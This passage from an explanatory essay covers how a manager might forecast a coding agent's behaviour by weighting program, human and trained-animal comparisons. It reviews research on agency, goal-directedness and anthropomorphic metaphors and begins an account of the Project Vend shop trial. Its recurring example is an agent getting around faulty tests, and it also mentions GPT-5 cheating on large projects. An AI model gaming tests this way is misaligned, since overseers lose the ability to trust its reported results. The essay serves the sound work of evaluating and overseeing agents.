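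4. She runs the tasks and records what happens.
5. She multiplies each comparison's weight by the probability she had written under it for what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
6. For the next event, she averages the three probabilities using the new weights.

She has to write the numbers first because a comparison as flexible as the human one could explain either result afterwards.

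A forecaster saves time and money by choosing events on which the comparisons disagree. Suppose she gives an event a probability of 0.2 under the program comparison and 0.7 under the human one. If the event happens, the odds shift towards the human comparison by a factor of 3.5 (0.7 against 0.2). If it doesn't, they shift towards the program comparison by a factor of about 2.7 (0.8 against 0.3). The events should be things the agent does, because an agent can easily imitate statements of good intention.

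She should also avoid writing a probability of 0 or 1. If she writes 0 for an outcome under one comparison and that outcome happens, the comparison's weight falls to zero, and no later success can raise it.

### An example in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The manager starts with equal weights of one third, and these four events then happen:

| What the agent did | Program | Human | Animal |
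|---|---|---|---|
| Left a test file alone when told not to edit it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reported a faulty test after she added a sentence on why tests matter | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Got around a faulty test that it had no way to report | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Finished a routine task in under 20 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.027 | 0.126 | 0.080 |
| New weight | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

She divides each product by their sum, 0.233, to get the new weights. The program comparison had the highest weight, 0.45, after the agent left the test file alone. It fell behind when the extra sentence made a difference, because a program that already has its instructions should follow them without being given a reason.

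She learned nothing about the comparisons from the 20-minute task. All three forecasts were 0.5, so either result would have halved every product, and rescaling would have cancelled the change. She did learn something about how long such tasks take, but she could have left the event off the list.

Her next question is whether the agent will get around the tests on a task that is too hard for it to do honestly. She gives this 0.2 under the program comparison, 0.5 under the human and 0.9 under the animal. Her forecast is

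0.12 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.9 ≈ 0.60.

This forecast is higher than the leading comparison's 0.5 because the animal comparison still has a third of the weight. Using only the leading comparison would ignore that information.

The weights show only which comparison predicted best, and even that one may predict poorly. Adding a column for a coin, with 0.5 for every event, gives a baseline. The coin's product over the four events is 0.0625, so the program comparison did worse than the coin and the animal comparison only slightly better. With so few events, one different result could also have changed the order.

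Forecasters often add up penalties instead of multiplying probabilities. The penalty for each event is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The totals are 3.61 for the program, 2.07 for the human, 2.53 for the animal and 2.77 for the coin. These totals contain the same information as the products and are easier to handle when there are hundreds of events.

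### Separate weights for separate questions

Suppose the manager also asks the agent to count the letters in three misspelled words without using tools, and it gets all three wrong. She had given each mistake a probability of 0.8 under the program comparison, because she knew that the agent processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. She had given each a probability of 0.2 under the human comparison and 0.5 under the animal comparison, because knowing how dogs behave doesn't help her predict spelling.

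If she puts these events in the same table, the human comparison's weight drops from 0.54 to 0.04 and the program's rises to 0.56. Her forecast that the agent will get around the tests on the hard task then falls from 0.60 to 0.49, although misspelled words give her no reason to change it. A comparison can predict errors well but dispositions badly, so she needs separate weights for each kind of question. Each set of weights then rests on fewer events and takes longer to become informative.

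### Agents and Devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, formalized this contest for two of Dennett's stances, the physical and the intentional, leaving out the design stance. They call a system a device if an observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it tries to achieve.

The same thing can often be described either by a rule or by a goal, and the two descriptions can be compared by how well they predict for their length. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The rule for the network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary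 numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. Let M_d be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the average for the agent descriptions. If both start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

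They tried this on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle follows a rule that chooses each move based only on its last move and what is in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, and they allowed for occasional departures from each. Treated as an agent, the triangle tries to reach one of the four balloons, taking a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They averaged over different values of ε so that a clumsy agent could still count as an agent.

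The experimenters moved the triangle themselves and then calculated the penalties, where a lower number means a better prediction:

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
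| Set off for one balloon, then went to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The probabilities are rounded. For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description, a short rule about turning, predicted its moves much better than any of the four goals did, though a person might be tempted to say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

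In the random run, neither description predicted the triangle's behaviour better than chance. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have produced a penalty of about 138.6, which is lower than either description's. The method still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, which could be mistaken for a finding without the coin's column for comparison.

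The triangle that changed balloons counted as an agent only because the researchers had allowed agents to change their goals. When each agent had to keep one goal, the agent description's penalty was 92.14 and the device description was favoured by odds of about a trillion to one. So the same moves can be overwhelming evidence for or against an agent, depending on which kinds of agent the observer considered.

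This test is also coarser than the manager's, because her human and animal comparisons both fall on the agent side of the formula. To tell them apart, she would have to give each a different goal, such as a correct program or a passing score.

### Whether behaviour can identify an agent

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, question whether behaviour can settle such a matter even in principle. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any real observer knows. The theorist tries to find a goal and a set of beliefs for which this behaviour is the best possible. The goal is always to make some success happen at least once.

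They show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, so that it always responds to the same history in the same way, there is even a goal for which its behaviour is the single best way to act. To construct this interpretation, the theorist supposes the system believes that any move other than the one it makes would permanently end its chances of success. This method works for a triangle running in circles as well as for one heading for a balloon.

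McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove these results in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* and say the results cast doubt on Orseau and colleagues' attempt to distinguish agents from non-agents. Being the best way to reach some goal can't set agents apart if it is true of everything.

The objection is a bigger problem for the definition of an agent than for forecasting. A forecaster can use a goal such as "reach the magenta balloon" to assign a probability to the system's next move, but can't use the all-purpose goal, because it consists of whatever the system turned out to do. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the trivial reading will rarely if ever be fruitful, and they name the lack of any way to rank readings as a limitation of their framework. The objection still holds in one respect, because whether a system counts as an agent always depends on a list of goals that somebody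 chose.

Orseau and colleagues had met a related difficulty. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a planner that pursues goals, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed amount to the length of its description. Penalising long computations would reduce this problem, but their scheme doesn't count the computation that agents use for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. They suggest penalising the agent descriptions to compensate. Whether something is classed as an agent therefore depends partly on which penalties the observer chooses.

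Behaviour can also mislead an observer about a system's beliefs. McGregor and colleagues describe a system that wants to succeed at least once. After its first move, there is a 90% chance that it has succeeded and is in place X, and a 10% chance that it has failed and is in place Y. Action A would bring another success in X, which the system doesn't need, and action B would bring its first success in Y. Since it can't tell where it is, its best choice is always B. An observer would think the system believed it was in Y, when it chose B because it had nothing left to gain in X.

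Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead look inside the system. They call it an agent if its internal states can be read consistently as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. The beliefs need not be true. This test requires exact Bayesian updating. It also requires full knowledge of how the internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. It is therefore far from usable on a language model.

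### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree instead of classifying a system as either an agent or a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a supposed goal predicts what it does. A low score may only mean that the researcher tried the wrong goals. Two systems that behave almost identically can also get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so end up in different surroundings. According to the paper, measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

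For language models, the main difficulty is separating a lack of effort from a lack of ability. A coding agent that fails to repair a program may be unable to find the bug, or it may be able to but give up early. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. A later paper reports that goal-directedness in this sense differed measurably from performance and carried over from one task to another. This matters to forecasters because it would let them use a model's goal-directedness on one task to help predict its behaviour on the next.

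That later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a grid much like the yellow triangle's. The model was given the whole map as text and had to move to a goal one step at a time. Across five grid sizes and six wall densities, it chose worse moves as the grids grew larger and more crowded. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's performance didn't depend on incidental features of the layout.

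They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected this key in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without the key (71% against 76%).

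A forecaster who assumed only that the model wanted to reach the goal would have predicted most of its moves, but not its attraction to the key. This may be because keys in stories and games nearly always open something, so a model trained on human text would tend to treat a key as worth having. Arghal and colleagues did not test this explanation. A trained animal might also go for the key if keys had earned it rewards before, so the result doesn't clearly favour either comparison.

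They also used small classifiers to read the model's position and the goal's position from the model's activations. This recovered a rough map, and the model's moves broadly agreed with it. A wrong move may therefore come from a wrong map rather than a weak goal. The difference matters to a forecaster because a better description of the surroundings could correct a wrong map but wouldn't strengthen a goal.

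All of this concerns one fairly small model in a very simple world, and critics think the whole approach has deeper problems. As Arghal and colleagues summarise, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or coarse, under uncertainty, and when several agents interact. A manager's agents usually face all of these conditions. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are limits to what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour if its picture of the world is inaccurate or conditions change.

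### Where the weights go wrong

The manager's simpler procedure has some of the same weaknesses. Each comparison has many variants. The human comparison, for example, covers both a conscientious engineer, who might have a 0.1 chance of getting around a faulty test, and a contractor paid for each passing test, who might have a 0.9 chance. If she decides which one she meant after seeing the result, the human comparison will fit whatever the agent does. She can give each variant its own column and divide the human comparison's starting weight among them, so that adding variants doesn't give it an advantage. Even then, she is scoring her own idea of an engineer, and a colleague might fill in that column differently.

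Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that each event is separate evidence, which is wrong when one habit produces several of them. Suppose the manager gives the agent four more tasks with the same kind of faulty test, and it gets around all four tests. With the same probabilities as before, the animal comparison's weight rises from 0.34 to 0.66 and the human comparison's falls to 0.33. But if the agent uses the same trick every time, she learns little from the extra runs. She would do better to treat the batch as one event, such as "it gets around at least three of five similar tests", and use her remaining effort to test a different situation.

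A new model may not behave like the last one either. GPT-4 was very unlike a person in the gap it showed between common and rare tasks, and OpenAI's o1 closed most of that gap. The option to flag a task changed GPT-5's behaviour far more than Claude Opus 4.1's. When the manager's supplier replaces the model, she could move each weight halfway back toward one third. In the example, the weights would become 0.22, 0.44 and 0.34, and the forecast for the hard task would fall only from 0.60 to 0.57. The choice of halfway is arbitrary, and a large change in how the developer trains its models would justify going further.

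### Prediction without a metaphor

The manager could forecast from the agent's own record instead of using any of the three comparisons. If the agent has got around the faulty test in 12 of 100 similar tasks, 12% is a sensible forecast for the next one. The forecast should be good as long as the tasks, the model and the scaffold stay the same.

She can't tell from a record of this kind which of the tasks will go wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The model averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, and someone who knows only this average has to give the easiest and the hardest problem the same chance of success.

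They therefore drew up 18 scales to score what each question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people think. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample of its scores.

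A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability. For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, to predict each model's success from the demand scores and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

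They measured how well the forecasts separated successes from failures with a figure called AUROC. It is the chance that a question the model got right had a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
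| Demand scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The stated probabilities were also close to the actual success rates. They were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 for new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the fine-tuned model. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the scales were only marginally better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, but more clearly better calibrated.

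Microsoft's web article *ADeLe*, which covers the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the paper's 2025 version, the AUROC for these two models was 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% is probably an AUROC rather than the share of forecasts that came true.

Reasoning models were harder to predict. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think too few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the best models. Current agents are much stronger than o1, so predictions about them could be less accurate unless someone adds harder questions. The material also had few tasks that required a model to act and respond to what happens.

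Task results can also depend on one another, so a record of 100 tasks may contain much less than 100 tasks' worth of evidence. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the *Nature* version, cite a finding by Siska and colleagues that models' results on different test questions are correlated, partly because the questions share points of failure. Accounting for this can change how models rank on major benchmarks.

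### When a comparison still adds something

The demand scales forecast capabilities but not dispositions, although Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for dispositions. The manager therefore has only the agent's record and the comparisons to help answer the question about faulty tests.

While the record is short, she could count her forecast of 0.60 for the hard task as five observed tasks, in three of which the agent got around the tests. If she then runs five such tasks and the agent gets around the tests in one, her new forecast is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%. After 100 tasks with 12 such cases, it is 15 / 105, or about 14%, close to the observed 12%. She has to judge how many tasks the comparison should count as, and a low number is safer for comparisons that have barely beaten the coin.

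Comparisons also help when conditions are about to change. An agent's record on tasks where it couldn't report a faulty test doesn't show what it would do if it could. The human comparison suggests that it would cheat less, while the animal comparison suggests that this depends on whether training ever rewarded reporting. Both predictions are reasons to run a small trial before changing the instructions for everyone.

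The two approaches can also work together. The trained-animal comparison implies that an agent gains most from cheating on tasks where honest work seldom passes. The manager could use demand scales to find the tasks her agent would probably fail if it worked honestly, and test it for cheating on those. Consistent with the comparison, GPT-5 cheated far more on large projects than on short problems, though those tasks also differed in other ways.

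She should keep the agent's record as a column in the spreadsheet, beside the comparisons and the coin, and score it the same way. If a comparison keeps scoring worse than the record on some kind of question, she can stop using it for questions of that kind.

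## How a comparison misleads the person who uses it

The manager's spreadsheet can correct her comparisons only if she accurately records what the agent did. She may interpret the same work differently if she thinks of the agent as a senior engineer rather than an intern, and the comparison then affects the record meant to test it. Experiments with chatbots show that a few words of description can change how people judge the same service.

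### One travel assistant, several descriptions

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip from Montreal with a chatbot's help. Most participants first read that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no description. Other people had already rated the toddler as warm but not competent, the executive as competent but not warm, the professional as both and the teenager as neither.

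The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who typed neutral replies using a fixed list of flights and hotels. The workers did not know which description a participant had read. After the researchers had excluded 13 people who suspected that a human was answering, 140 remained. These are their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
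|---|---|---|
| Usability they expected | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to use the bot again | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The people who had expected less gave higher ratings afterwards. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, meaning that people judge an experience by how far it differs from their expectations. They also suggest that people forgive fewer mistakes in an assistant described as an expert. But usability ratings rose in both groups, so even the people who had expected more found the bot more usable than they had expected. Disappointment would explain their lower ratings, but a smaller pleasant surprise would explain them equally well.

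The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of words used in the conversations, so the ratings changed even though the conversations hardly did. But people who read a warm description were more willing to cooperate with the bot and talked to it for about four minutes longer.

A second experiment, which brought the total to 260 participants, used five warm metaphors of increasing competence. The intention to use the bot again fell from 4.42 for the toddler to 3.35 for the trained professional. In a third experiment, 80 other people only read the descriptions, and their interest in trying the bot averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.5 for the others. Describing a service as competent therefore attracts people to it but lowers their opinion of it once they have used it.

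The sessions were short, and a person played the bot, so it performed as well as a person. An agent that worked badly might not benefit from being introduced as a toddler. Participants gave opinions of the bot but didn't predict what it would do next, so the experiments don't show how much a description harms prediction. They do give the manager a reason to record events that don't depend on her opinion, such as whether the work passed the faulty test. When she has to judge quality, she could ask a colleague who hasn't heard the agent described.

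### A god, a dog and an avocado

*Great Chain of Agents* (Jung, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to nonhuman metaphors. With a chatbot as their guide, 341 online workers either looked up a bird's place in the scientific classification or sorted pictures of birds by beak shape. The chatbot appeared as God, a trained professional, a dog, an avocado or a book, or had no character.

Workers enjoyed the tasks less with the book chatbot than with the dog, the professional or the chatbot without a character, but they reported less mental effort with it than with God, the professional or the avocado. The God chatbot did worst. Workers found it harder to use and more tiring than the chatbot without a character. On the picture task, average reported effort on a scale from 0 to 100 was 38 with God, 23 with no character and 18 with the book. On the other task, the book had no advantage over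 having no character.

The researchers found no significant differences in trust, accuracy or speed. A metaphor can evidently change how work feels without measurably changing how well people do it, although with about 28 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also isolated the metaphor less well than the travel experiment did, because the chatbot's lines changed with its character. God opened with "Greetings, I am the lord thy god", and the avocado promised to nourish the worker. Some of the differences they did find may come from the script or the picture rather than the metaphor.

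### What people compare AI with

People also bring their own comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups.

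The largest groups were tools and brains (10% each), search engines (9%), assistants and robots (8% each) and computers (7%). Children made up 4%, friends 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. Only 2% of people chose an animal, so few people will ask unprompted what training rewarded, which is the question the trained-animal comparison raises.

During the survey, human-like metaphors became 34% more common, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. Metaphors of teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those of computers and search engines became less common. Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like a metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it".

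The metaphors people used were also linked to their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Adding the metaphors and their scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

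Cheng and colleagues note that their data can't show what caused what. Someone who already trusts AI may choose a flattering comparison, and everyone had to produce a metaphor just before answering the trust questions. The survey asked about AI in general and ended in August 2024, so it is weak evidence of how people now think about agents that work on their own.

### A name taken for a finding

McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) identified an error that researchers make about their own programs. A programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they were supposed to show. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short web article, he suggests calling that part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands. He warns that the programmer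 "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

Melanie Mitchell applied the idea to tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers had given benchmarks names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when programs beat the human score, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had beaten people on particular sets of questions that didn't measure reading in general.

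A coding agent's scaffold can contain such names too. For example, a step called "independent review" might send the finished code back to the same model and ask whether it is correct. A manager who sees "independent review: passed" may feel that somebody has checked the work, although a copy of the model is likely to miss the same mistakes. She is making this error if her only evidence for an ability is the label. To correct it, she can rename the step "step 7", write down what it does, and then decide how much to rely on it.

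Technical vocabulary can mislead people from other fields in the same way. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) warns that words such as "learn", "memorize" and "hallucinate" can lead people to think that a model works as a human mind does. It recommends treating them as terms of art whose technical definitions have little to do with human mechanisms. A lawyer who reads that a model has "memorized" a book should therefore ask how the researchers measured memorization before drawing conclusions based on human memory.

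### From one human trait to all the others

People readily see minds in things. In a classic experiment, participants watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Fluent language is a much stronger cue. Freire and colleagues call its effect linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They say that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. They think grammar may contribute, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the role of a speaker.

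The error is to see one human trait in an agent and assume it has the rest. An agent can recognise and describe a mistake without retaining anything for the next task. So if the manager's agent breaks a program and writes a convincing apology, she may be wrong to expect it to be more careful next week, as an employee who apologised probably would be. People who make this error often say that since the agent can do one thing, it must be able to do another.

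Freire and colleagues recommend describing each capacity separately, according to the evidence for it. For the apology, the manager would check whether the agent noticed the mistake, whether it repaired the damage, and whether it avoids the same mistake in a new conversation. She would have to start a new conversation to check the last of these.

### Denying an ability because it looks different

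Morgan's canon protects people from overestimating an animal's mental abilities, but people can also underestimate a language model's. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways this happens. The first, which the paper calls auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Something else may have caused the failure, as when a student who knows the subject fails an exam because of nervousness.

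One example involves matching a verb with a distant subject in sentences with nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did this better than language models. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced.

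Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation any number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Someone who tested it only after a few repetitions would have concluded that it couldn't work out which object was too big.

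The second error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from people, however well it performs. Their example is a network that adds numbers by a general method of its own. If the method works for sums the network has never seen, the network can add. Having a stored list of answers would not count as being able to add, because the list would fail on new sums.

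Someone is probably making the first error if they treat one failed test as conclusive, and the second if no amount of success on new problems would change their mind. The remedy for both is more testing. The manager can give the agent the instructions and tools she would give a new employee, allow it more time, and then try problems unlike the ones it has already solved. The agent's method still matters for prediction, because an unfamiliar method may fail in unexpected cases. The number-based rules in Mitchell's grid puzzles, for instance, would fail if someone numbered the colours differently.

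### Keeping a comparison that has failed

A person who allows for hidden causes of failure can easily protect a favourite comparison. Mitchell and Martha Lewis found that models got worse at certain letter puzzles when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported that models matched people on such puzzles, replied that the scrambled version also requires counting, which models do badly without tools. That may be right, but if people explained every failure this way, no result could count as evidence that the models lack the ability.

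Webb's reply is testable. If counting is the problem, a model that can count by running code should do about as well with the scrambled alphabet as with the ordinary one. A defence that doesn't lead to such a test gives no reason to keep the comparison.

The same thing can happen with any comparison. Someone who thinks of the agent as a program may call each ignored instruction a bug, and someone who thinks of it as an employee may say it was having a bad day. In both cases, the person keeps changing the explanation after each surprise but doesn't change the forecasts. The manager can protect herself by deciding in advance what would make her give up the comparison. For example, she could stop using the employee comparison to predict what the agent will do with faulty tests if its forecasts are less accurate than coin flips over her next 20 separate situations.

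### A comparison that suits someone's interest

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. When he took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

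In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this argument as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. A company is responsible for the information on its own website, whether a fixed page or a chatbot supplies it, so the tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked. Only a comparison with an independent person would have helped the airline. Comparing the chatbot with an employee probably wouldn't have, because companies usually have to answer for what their staff tell customers.

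Khadpe and colleagues had people rate the published descriptions of five well-known chatbots. The descriptions made the chatbots seem about as competent as a recent graduate or a trained professional. Their third experiment showed that such descriptions attract users, which gives companies a reason to use them whether or not they are accurate.

A comparison chosen because it serves someone's interests often changes with the situation. A supplier might call its agent an expert colleague in an advertisement and a mere tool after it has deleted a customer's files. A manager can ask how the supplier would describe the agent if its interests were reversed, and then ask for the test results that support either description. She should test her own comparisons the same way, since she may want to believe that the agent she bought is a careful engineer.

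### Whether to stop using human words

Researchers disagree about whether to avoid human terms or use them with care. Mitchell's essay warns against them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They identify five assumptions behind these terms, including that a model has to reason in ordinary language and that researchers should evaluate it with tests made for people. For each, they describe a little-explored alternative that doesn't start from the human case.

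"The Persona Selection Model", by three Anthropic researchers, argues that it is productive to reason about the Assistant in human terms. Its best evidence is that such reasoning explains why training a model on insecure code made it broadly malicious only when the users in the training examples had not asked for insecure code. A forecaster who refuses to use words like "malicious" would struggle even to describe this result.

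Each side's evidence has gaps. Counting human terms shows that they are common but doesn't show that they cause errors, and Ibrahim and Cheng themselves call the assumptions often useful. The travel experiment shows that descriptions can change people's opinions, but most of the metaphors it compared were human. On the other side, researchers explained many of the results about personas only after seeing them, and the human comparison has been poor at predicting how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic also sells an assistant with a human-like character, though this is no reason to doubt the results, since researchers elsewhere obtained several of them.

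The two sides are also partly discussing different uses of words. McDermott objected to using a name as evidence, while the persona researchers use human terms to make testable predictions. If the manager replaces "honest" with "G0034", she can still record how often her agent reports faulty tests, but she loses her reason to expect that it will also admit a missed deadline. It seems better to keep the human word and test the predictions she bases on it than to ban the word or trust it without testing.

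It would help to know whether people predict an agent better when it describes itself in human terms. In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) present a platform that could test this. A simulated wheeled robot drives to a shelf in a bookshop, and a language model explains the movement in terms of beliefs, purposes or machinery. The platform is designed to keep the robot's behaviour the same while the explanation changes. Researchers could then ask viewers what the robot will do next and compare how accurate their answers are under each explanation. Pisaneschi and colleagues ask, among other questions, which explanations help people predict and which only make them more trusting.

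### Interfaces that show the differences

Some designers would change the screen instead of the vocabulary. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that chat windows present the human comparison before the model produces any text. The windows copy messaging apps, with turns, pauses and blinking dots that suggest a person thinking. In January 2026, ChatGPT's opening screen displayed the question "Where should we begin?", while Claude's displayed the notice that it is an AI and can make mistakes in the smallest type on the page.

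So et al. want interfaces to make the differences from humans as noticeable as the similarities. Their designs range from ones that play down human features to ones that exaggerate them until they become uncomfortable. The first kind shows the system behind the answer, including its training text, the people who labelled the data and the energy it uses. So et al. have drawn animations that show parts of the process while the user waits for a reply. They also discuss objects, such as a music generator built into a portable stereo and a talking parrot on the user's shoulder.

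They call their paper a design provocation, and it is best read as a set of ideas to test. They accept that such designs would make systems slower and more awkward to use, but cite research in which friction, such as showing several answers to one question, made people think more critically. Some of the differences they want to show would do little to help people predict an agent's behavior. Knowing how much energy an answer used doesn't help the manager guess whether the agent will get around a test. She would learn more from a screen that showed which instructions had dropped out of the context window and what, if anything, the agent would keep for the next task.

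### Seeing people as language models

People can also be misled by comparing humans to models. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the mistaken belief that human thought works like a large language model. Capraro thinks this belief could spread in two ways. People may infer from models' humanlike writing that humans think the way models do. Terms such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination" are also becoming everyday words for describing the mind.

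Capraro accepts some of these comparisons, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. He thinks the mistake is to treat these similarities as a full account of human thought and leave out the body, feelings, personal history and responsibility to others. He suggests that this mistake could lead employers to see workers as replaceable producers of text, or doctors to attend to what patients say and overlook how ill they look. He presents these effects as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

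The belief would also make comparing the agent to a human a poor way to predict its behavior. A manager who thinks that her programmers merely continue patterns will expect them and the agent to fail in the same ways. She may then see no need to ask whether the agent has anything like a programmer's memory of last month's failure or her worry about facing her colleagues.

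## A worked case: an AI agent that runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They later repeated the trial with newer models, and Andon Labs also runs a simulated version in which models can compete. These trials provide enough material to apply the whole procedure to one agent, from stating the questions to scoring the comparisons.

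### The shop and its simulated version

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Its instructions said that it owned the machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

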